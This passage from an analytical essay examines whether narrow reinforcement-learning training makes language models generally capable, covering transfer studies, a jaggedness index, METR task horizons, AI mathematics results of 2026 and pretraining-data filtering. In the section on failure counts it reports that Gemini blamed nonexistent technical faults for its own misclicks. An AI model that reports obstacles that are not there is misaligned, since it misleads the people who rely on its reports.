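Skill could also generalize across task length, if training on short tasks made a model better at longer ones. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained three sizes of model on tasks of up to 14 tool calls (requests to outside software) and tested them on tasks that took 16 to 28. The two larger models improved on the longer tasks. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse on them late in training.

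Another 1.7-billion-parameter model, in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), failed more dramatically. It learned four-step tasks perfectly but completed only 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. Random errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain this, because a model that completes a quarter of eight-step tasks would then complete only half of four-step ones (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The model had apparently learned to do four-step tasks without learning to continue past four steps. After training on sixteen-step tasks, it completed 17 of 20, so its size wasn't the main obstacle.

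### When one domain gets in another's way

Training in one domain sometimes causes small but consistent losses in others. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B only on mathematics raised its mathematics average from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered its chat and instruction-following scores by about a point each. Training it only on instruction following lowered its mathematics and chat scores by about the same amount.

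Training in one domain can also make the next one harder to learn. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained a model on chat and then mathematics, or the reverse. Training on the second subject made the model worse at the first, and the earlier training sometimes limited how much it gained from the second. This shouldn't happen if learning one field always made a model quicker to learn others. Xi and colleagues saw much less interference when they trained agents in one environment after another. An agent that learned shopping before crafting scored 82.5 on crafting, compared with 80.9 for one that learned only crafting. They compared only final scores, though, so the result doesn't show whether learning shopping first reduced the practice needed for crafting.

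### Creating ability or drawing it out

All the language models in these experiments had been trained on text about mathematics, shopping, programming and many other subjects before the narrow training began. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made them use abilities they already had. In that case, a model's improvement at science after training on mathematics would reflect its broad pretraining and would not be evidence that narrow training creates general skill.

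Researchers usually test this by giving the original model many tries. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more reliable, but it could already find a solution occasionally before training.

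*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises evidence that trained models do better than the original models when each gets a few tries, but that the original models often catch up when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model seemed able to solve only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 tries. Short training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly, although 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% when presentation was ignored in marking. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining didn't supply.

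That claim seems too strong. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial world of symbols and rules, so they knew exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more tries. They then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 tries, it found valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 tries before training. It also applied the shortcuts it had learned to a kind of problem that the training had never required it to solve. But the result in the artificial world depended on pretraining that had already organised the basic steps into useful procedures.

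Other researchers have also trained models to solve problems they previously couldn't solve even with many tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements at 256 tries for three model families, though a teacher supplied guidance on the hardest problems, so the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Cheng and colleagues found that their smaller original model caught up with the trained one at 64 tries on competition mathematics, but that the trained models stayed ahead on zebra puzzles.

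The two sides may be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simple steps until the model can combine them. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about six times in a million tries, so 1,024 tries will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed 35% of the time. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

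In Cheng and colleagues' results, transfer was broadest in mathematics, programming and science, which were common in pretraining and where reinforcement learning seemed mainly to draw out existing ability. It was weakest in domains like logic puzzles, where the models seemed to be learning something new. These experiments give little support to the idea that narrow training creates general skill. They fit better with the idea that pretraining supplies many abilities and later training makes some easier to use.

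Those abilities could still include general ones, like the habits that Gandhi and colleagues' model picked up from mathematical writing. Office training may have strengthened a habit of checking its work, which the model had learned from text on many subjects. The source of an ability makes little difference to a developer hoping to build a narrow system. If practice at office work makes the model better at software, the model has gained an ability the developer didn't train.

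### How far transfer has reached

| Study | Training | Test | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | Other reasoning | 30.2 to 51.0 | Two-thirds of the gain is on one test and probably reflects answer format |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics | Other subjects | Small loss that grew | An average can hide gains in some subjects |
| Cheng and colleagues | One of six reasoning domains | The other five | Clear gains in mathematics, programming and science, little elsewhere | Pretraining covered those three subjects best |
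| *SPIRAL* | Three simple games | Mostly mathematics | Up to 10.5 points, but 2.0 for a model already tuned to follow instructions | Games may only draw out existing ability |
| Xi and colleagues | One agent environment | Four others | 3.4 points on average, ranging from −18 to +18 | Much of the effect depends on how similar the environments are |
| *Paying Less Generalization Tax* | One agent environment | Two or three others | 16 of 18 scores fell | The models had just practised some of the test environments |
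| Ritchie and colleagues | Office work | Software engineering | 20.5% to 26.3% | One run, with imitation of another model and some terminal work |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Programming and search | General tool use | No improvement | The models compared may differ in other ways |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Programming | Other agentic work, mathematics and reasoning | Improvement | Earlier training had covered these areas |

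Transfer is large and reliable between easy and hard tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points. Transfer is also common between neighbouring domains, such as searching and shopping or two kinds of programming. It has also occurred from office work to software and from games to mathematics, but those gains were smaller and have more possible explanations. None of the experiments in the table tests transfer as distant as from mathematics to persuasion, or from software to running a real laboratory.

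## Uneven abilities in language models

Current models good enough to do research mathematics still have some strange basic weaknesses. We would expect few of these if practice in one domain greatly improved steering in all the others. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they judge it against the typical human profile of abilities. The term comes from a 2023 study of professionals using AI by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it.

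### An index of jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by working out how far a model is from the human average on each task:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

- x is the model's score.
- μ is the average human score.
- σ is the standard deviation of human scores.

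They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one wildly superhuman score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)²)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations better at every task.

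Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Humans average 6.24 questions on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a z of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50.

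| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues give these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to show that models' abilities are becoming more even. The fall in J is also partly due to the tests. The maximum score on AIME is 15, so z can't go above 2.50 there, and Gemini 3 Pro had much more room to improve on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on harder tasks.

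J also depends on which people a model is compared with. The mathematics average comes from experts. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would have made its J about 2.0.

### Questions that are easy for people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that language models do badly. They wrote 544 questions that need no expertise, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

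The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Random errors alone would cause some of that drop, since a model that makes them 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities but not to have used them reliably.

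We can't use the exam to estimate how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected for weaknesses. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual input than with text and symbols. Longer reasoning should have helped more if the models were mainly failing at planning, so the main problem was probably visual perception.

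### Task lengths across domains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares domains by how long a task a model can complete. Leaving out an adjustment for lucky guesses, it models the chance of success as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.
- β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks.

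With β at 0.6, a model has an 80% chance of success only on tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon. METR found roughly this ratio for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's time horizons as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the best models of the time had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Horizons in both groups of tasks were growing at similar rates, while the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

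A 50-fold gap is less than two years of growth for a horizon that doubles every four months, and METR put computer use about two years behind. The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while tasks taking five hours were much more difficult. If computer use is similar, a model with a three-minute horizon could be quite close in ability to one with a 30-minute horizon.

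METR compared few domains, and only computer use had such short horizons. Its benchmarks covered hardly any of the skills needed in management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

Abilities can be just as uneven within one domain. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the formula gives it a 44% to 59% chance of success on each attempt. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those chances applied to every task, GPT-5 would be expected to succeed on all six attempts for at most about 4% of them. So software tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ greatly in difficulty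 for a model.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

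AI companies' own work shows the same unevenness. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which describes how its agents help with research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that forecasts extrapolated from METR's results overstate the length of task that agents can do with 80% reliability by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The forecasts are Naam's reconstructions, not METR's measurements, but a large gap between tidy test tasks and messy real ones would be unsurprising, since METR found that agents did worse on messier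 tasks.

### Four kinds of failure

A model can fail because of poor perception, missing knowledge, poor memory, or poor steering. Only poor steering is direct evidence against the idea that steering skill is general. A skilled military commander with bad eyesight may misread a map without being any worse at strategy.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine (11%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three (4%). Three people averaged 96%. These models were very good at reasoning and programming, so skill in those fields doesn't guarantee even ordinary vision.

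**Missing knowledge.** *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in French trivia. Models beat five French speakers on the six topics the models found easiest but did worse than the speakers on the six hardest. On those hardest topics, the speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models were close to guessing at every level. Beginner questions are easy for people because most have come across the answers, but they are no easier than expert questions for a model whose training data barely covered the topic.

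**Memory.** Language models don't normally retain what they learn on a job after it ends, unless someone saves notes for them or retrains them. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly to test whether they can improve with practice. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience.

Newer models are better at games than older ones. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models could barely beat this card-based video game a few months earlier, while newer ones win more than 90% of the time on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. But this is improvement from one model to the next, whereas EBR-bench tests whether a single model improves over repeated games. A person who had lost at *Earthborne Rangers* ten times would usually know what to try differently in the eleventh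 game.

A model might do poorly on EBR-bench because it loses track of what happened in earlier games, or because it keeps repeating a bad strategy despite having a good record of those games. The second would be a failure to correct errors, which is part of steering, rather than a failure of memory.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. When someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said only that it would think about it. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Claude surely knew that 100 is more than 15 and that shops need to charge more than they pay. It seems to have lost sight of the goal of making money, and to have overlooked the obvious need to find out what the cubes cost.

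A failure of steering is evidence against generality when the same system steers well in another domain that is at least as hard. An agent that forgets its goal in every domain steers badly, but its low level of skill might be perfectly general. Project Vend may be evidence against generality, since Claude could already carry out fairly long programming tasks at the time. But a shop has customers who bargain, joke and try to trick the shopkeeper, so running one may be harder than programming.

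### How often each kind occurs

No published study seems to have sorted failures in the same set of agent tasks into all four kinds. The closest is OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer desktop. OSWorld attributes 75% of the examined failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so bad steering would account for at most a quarter.

That figure is from an early study, and METR doubts that clicking explains all of the weakness at computer use. Agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure and had less need to interpret a picture of it.

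In the text simulation of household tasks described in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, where perception isn't a problem, strong systems' largest source of error was failing to act on what they knew. Sinha and colleagues estimated that 20% to 48% of failed runs, depending on the task, involved repeating earlier mistakes. Poor steering therefore seems to cause a large share of failures in text and perhaps a small share on a screen, though different researchers counted different things.

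The counts also depend on which error is blamed for a failure. Toner describes a project in which several models competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini wrote a blog post about the technical faults that had hindered it, including a "publish" button that didn't respond. Almost none of these faults were real, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without realising it. The first error was one of perception or control, but a person who kept missing a button would soon suspect their own aim and might zoom in or use the keyboard.

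Suppose researchers examine 100 failed runs. In 75 of them, the first error is a missed click, and in 50 of those the screen shows that nothing has happened but the agent carries on. The other 25 fail because of bad plans. If we classify each run by its first error, bad steering accounts for 25% of failures. If we also count the runs in which the agent missed a clear chance to recover, it accounts for 75%. The OSWorld figure of 75% for clicks could therefore include many failures that also involved bad steering.

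### Why the gaps may last

Toner expects AI to keep improving and to stay uneven for some time, for four reasons:

- Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, so models improve faster at mathematics and programming than at business strategy or planning a child's summer.
- Some jobs are easy to put into text and others aren't. A programmer can paste in the code, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to deal with several awkward websites, outdated instructions and the people who can approve exceptions.
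- Some users face opponents who are trying to fool the AI. A scientist usually doesn't, but an army does.
- Some work is physical, or depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and rebuilds them when they don't quite work.

Toner adds that none of this rules out AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things.

Her points about context, opponents and physical work would also apply to a very capable person. An experienced manager with no passwords, no colleagues to ask and no way to leave the room would get little done at a university. AI could therefore remain unevenly useful even if its steering skill were completely general.

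The point about checking answers is more directly relevant to whether skill transfers. If skill gained in mathematics and programming transferred easily to other work, it would hardly matter that developers can't reward good business strategy. A lasting gap in performance between work that is easy to check and work that isn't would be evidence that little skill transfers, and METR's update seems to show such a gap.

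There are other explanations for METR's result, though. To design a test that METR's staff find useful, a model has to know what they already have and what they need, which depends partly on context. Ease of checking doesn't explain everything either. Models still miscount the mugs that have no steam, although the answer is very easy to check. Developers also focus on some skills more than others, as their spending on specialised training shows, so some gaps may remain just because nobody has tried hard to close them.

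Mollick gives a further reason in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He thinks models' inability to remember new tasks permanently may be harder to fix than developers expect, and that one such weakness can hold up a whole job. In his example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical studies in two days, work that would normally take about 12 work-years. The AI was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't email the original scientists for unpublished data. This caused less than 1% of the errors but meant the process still needed a person.

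A model that does nine parts of a job almost perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only 20% of the time will complete the job less than 20% of the time. Mollick, borrowing a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, calls such a weak part a "reverse salient", and expects AI to improve in sudden jumps as companies fix these parts one after another. For example, he says Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro made AI much better at presentations, because models could already summarise the material but couldn't draw good slides.

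Fixing a single weakness that affects many tasks can look like a gain in general skill, as when someone who has just learned to use a computer gets better at several jobs at once. Conversely, a model with excellent general planning skills could appear incompetent at all of those jobs until someone fixed how it clicks on buttons.

Others expect jaggedness to matter less over time. Mollick describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that human ability stays mostly fixed while AI improves so quickly that even its relatively weak skills will overtake ours. In terms of the index, a model's z values could rise from 2 and −1 to 12 and 9 (ignoring the limit on z). The model would be just as jagged as before, but far better than people at both tasks.

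### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it's a mistake to place AI and people on a single scale. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Their main reason is that there is no correct way to weight each kind of goal and environment, so equally reasonable weights could give very different scores. This problem also applies to the formal measures of generality.

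Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in vision, while another scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, the second system has the higher average, 60 to 50. If mathematics counts three times as much as vision, the first has the higher average, 70 to 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this makes them unintelligent. A high IQ test score doesn't prove that a system has broad abilities either. This seems right, and is a good reason not to give too much weight to the coffee mugs.

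The choice of weights matters less when abilities are correlated, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow. A model that beats another at everything scores higher under any weights. Language models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so a single number ranks them fairly well against each other. It works much worse for comparing a language model with a person, because their strengths are very different.

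The argument is about measurement, so someone could accept it and still believe that steering skill transfers between domains. For example, there may be no right way to weigh running against swimming in a score for overall athletic ability, but training for one can still improve the other.

### People are uneven too

Jaggedness depends on using people as the standard, as Morris and colleagues openly say. They count a model as smooth if it is strong and weak at the same things as people in general, even though no single person is equally good at everything. People would do badly by another standard, as with Goldfeder and colleagues' example of bats. Most people can't translate between 50 languages or read a book in a few seconds.

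People also make errors that look odd from outside. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered everyday reasoning questions twice. Those who got a question wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong the second time as those who got it right. Inattention and guessing can't fully explain this. Language models also tended to make the same errors as one another, and some questions misled both people and models.

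People also have uneven abilities, which is a fair reply to anyone who says that AI can't be generally intelligent because it makes silly mistakes. It is less helpful for defending the view that steering skill is general. Someone who can plan a military campaign but can't keep a household budget also steers well in one domain and badly in another, so comparing models with people like this doesn't make either of them evidence for transfer.

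## What each side predicts for trained AI

The evidence so far is consistent with three positions on what happens when developers train a system hard in one field. The single-skill position is that steering is mostly one ability, and that a system with that ability will do well in a new field once it has learned the basic facts. Yudkowsky is closest to this position. The mixed position is that some parts of steering, such as checking one's work, are general but achieve little without knowledge of the field. The specialist position, which is roughly the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, is that most of what makes a system good at steering in one field is useless outside it.

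On the mixed position, training a model in one field should help it a lot in other fields where it already gets the facts right, and only a little where it doesn't. Suppose a task succeeds only if the plan is sound and the facts are right, and that these are independent. Suppose also that training in programming raises a model's chance of making a sound plan from 50% to 90%. In a field where the model gets the facts right 90% of the time, its success rate rises from 45% to 81%. In a field where it gets them right only 10% of the time, the rate rises from 5% to 9%. On the single-skill position, the gain should be large in both fields, because the model would soon work out which facts it needed and get them. On the specialist position, it should be small in both, unless they overlap with programming.

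| | Single skill | Mixed | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in an unfamiliar domain | Good soon after learning the basics | Sensible habits, but poor results until the knowledge is there | Poor, and the habits don't carry over either |
| Cost of adding a domain | Low after the first | Mostly the cost of the knowledge | About the same each time, unless domains overlap |
| Whether gains arrive together | Yes, even if developers train only one domain | Yes, in domains the system already knows about | Only if developers train several domains |
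| Excellent at one thing and harmless at others | Only by training it to refuse, which leaves the ability in place | Possible, for as long as it can't get the missing knowledge | Possible, by not training it in the others |

Much of the evidence people cite fits more than one position. All three positions predict that a model trained on nearly everything will be good at many things, and that its benchmark scores will rise together if its developers work on all of them at once. The mixed and specialist positions both predict that companies will pay for practice in each industry. The finding that training on office work made a model test its software more often fits both the single-skill and mixed positions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, transfer was broadest in subjects that pretraining covered well. This fits the mixed position best, though overlap between the subjects could also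 explain it.

We could learn more from how much training each new domain takes. Suppose the first domain takes 1,000 practice tasks and every domain is equally hard. If nothing carries over, 20 domains take 20,000 tasks. If 300 of the first 1,000 tasks teach something general, each later domain takes 700, and the total is 14,300. If 900 of them do, each later domain takes 100, and the total is 2,900. AI companies probably have the records needed to distinguish these cases.

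### How developers trained the mathematical systems

Mathematics is a natural place to look for a system that excels at only one thing, because a proof depends on few facts about the world. If companies had built the systems behind the famous proofs of 2026 for mathematics alone, that would be good evidence that a system can excel at mathematics without being skilled in other domains. The companies don't always describe the training, but when they do, their accounts suggest that the systems were not built only for mathematics.

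In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and thought the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number grows faster than that. OpenAI described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model and said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built software around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular.

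| Result | System | How the developer describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI model | General-purpose |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | General-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics |
| A result related to the Riemann hypothesis, August 2026 | Research version of Claude | Training not described |
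| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | Later internal OpenAI model | Strong on benchmarks "including mathematics" |
| Hundreds of further results, October 2026 | The September model | Training not described |

The description of the Olympiad model comes from OpenAI's account of a later attempt at research problems. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Williams reports only that Alpöge worked with Claude.

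The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents, all copies of one model, proved that this breakdown can happen, 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's staff did some of the steering. They chose the problems and gave opposite versions of the question to different groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes, told them about the solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

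Most of the October results needed much less help. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, they came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. With only one prompt, the model must have chosen most of its own subgoals and abandoned its own bad ideas. It also failed often. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so even if each of the 722 papers settled a different one, it settled fewer than one in five.

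The August result in number theory also drew on software engineering skills. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where a certain function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros fit the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, an employee who isn't a mathematician ran the model in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, and mostly sent it encouragement. After 650 ideas had failed, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

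The "general-purpose" models that produced the proofs may still have had an enormous amount of practice at mathematics. Their success therefore doesn't show that skill at anything else produced the proofs, or that practice at proofs made the models better at anything else. It does show that developers didn't have to give up breadth to reach the frontier of mathematics. This counts somewhat against Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that specialists will usually outperform general models, but the comparison is uneven because the leading companies put most of their money into general models.

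Breadth within mathematics clearly helped with Erdős's problem. The proof applies ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, to a question about points in a plane. Number theorists knew these ideas well and geometers knew the question, but OpenAI says the connection came as a great surprise. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students similarly failed to connect a fortress with a tumour. A model that has read both literatures is more likely to notice such a connection than someone who has read only one. The mixed position predicts this, because the habit of looking for connections needs knowledge of both fields to be useful.

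OpenAI argues that the same abilities, such as keeping a long argument coherent, will be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, but the proof doesn't test this prediction of transfer. Williams mentions the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematical skill certainly doesn't guarantee every other ability. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove another old conjecture in July, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, and the same model did very badly on visual problems that are easy for people. But all three positions allow for failures of perception.

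### Forecasts from 2019 and 2021

Yudkowsky, Ngo and the engineer Eric Drexler made the forecasts below about generality before the current systems existed, and none gave probabilities or deadlines for them.

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky doubted that simply making GPT-3 bigger would lead to a true general intelligence. One reason was that nobody could make it search more deeply on hard problems, as people could with MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari. He expected the dangerous system to be one that becomes more capable when someone turns up a setting.

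Developers have since added dials of this kind. Reasoning models can spend more computation on a harder problem, and a company can run 10,000 agents instead of 100. So he seems to have been right about what was missing. No one can say whether size alone would have been enough, because developers also added reinforcement learning and tools, and people still disagree about what would count as a true general intelligence. The forecast doesn't help much in choosing between the three positions, because a specialist can also do better with more time to think.

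Yudkowsky also thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build if it didn't have to be an agent, though he added that he might turn out to be wrong. He imagined something like GPT-3 inside an outer program that directed the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess and Go. DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaProof was much like this. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and, together with a separate program for geometry, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A specialised prover can therefore get quite far, but it is still unknown whether one could have settled the problems of 2026, since general models settled them first.

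After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Williams. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. This conflicts somewhat with what he told Ngo in 2021, that he expected skill at theorem-proving to spread to dangerous abilities more slowly than other skills would. If a system can prove theorems without being an agent, a great proof isn't much of a warning by itself. The warning is stronger here because Claude is also a capable agent, but we knew Claude was a capable agent before the proof.

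Ngo forecast that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people "without having goals about real-world outcomes". In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he objects when Shah's summary calls the systems he had in mind "narrow AI", because he also meant general systems that only answer questions. The breadth of today's models is therefore not evidence against his forecast.

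He was right that mathematical ability could go very far, but it is harder to say whether he was right about goals. The systems of 2026 do much more than answer questions. Claude downloaded 54 papers while checking that its August result was new. But it was pursuing a goal that someone had given it, which tells us little about whether it has goals of its own. Nobody has published a comparison between these models and one that is equally good at mathematics but wasn't trained as an agent, so we don't know whether their mathematical ability depends on agency.

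Ngo also thought that an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days might forget what it was doing if it ran for a week or a month, because long-term memory is a specific skill that nobody had trained. Yudkowsky expected more to carry over. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. He said a further factor of ten wouldn't surprise him.

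Agents can now work for days, but this ability may not have come from training on short tasks, since developers now train models on long ones. The Navier–Stokes agents also had people to redirect them. The models that failed to improve over repeated games of *Earthborne Rangers* fit Ngo's expectation better.

Drexler's forecast was the closest of these to the specialist position. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. AI would increasingly help people develop new services as they needed them. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals of its own.

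If Drexler meant that each kind of task would have a separate system, he has turned out mostly wrong. Companies sell one model that writes software, drafts contracts and proves theorems. He was closer to right about how people would use AI, since most uses are still bounded tasks that end when the work is done. But a model that someone uses only to draft contracts may be able to do much else. Drexler's services would be safer than a general agent partly because of how people used them, and that part of their safety doesn't depend on whether steering skill is general.

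### Withholding a domain's knowledge

The mixed position suggests a way to keep a capable model harmless in one field, which is to remove that field from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter worked in two stages:

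1. Pass any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed at this stage.
2. Have a small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judge the rest and remove those that seem dangerous.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about topics such as dual-use virology. The questions are harmless, but answering them correctly indicates more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated ones.

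This shows that a developer can withhold knowledge of one field without damaging a model's other abilities, at least in small models. It doesn't refute the single-skill position, because even a brilliant strategist would fail a virology exam if they had never read about viruses.

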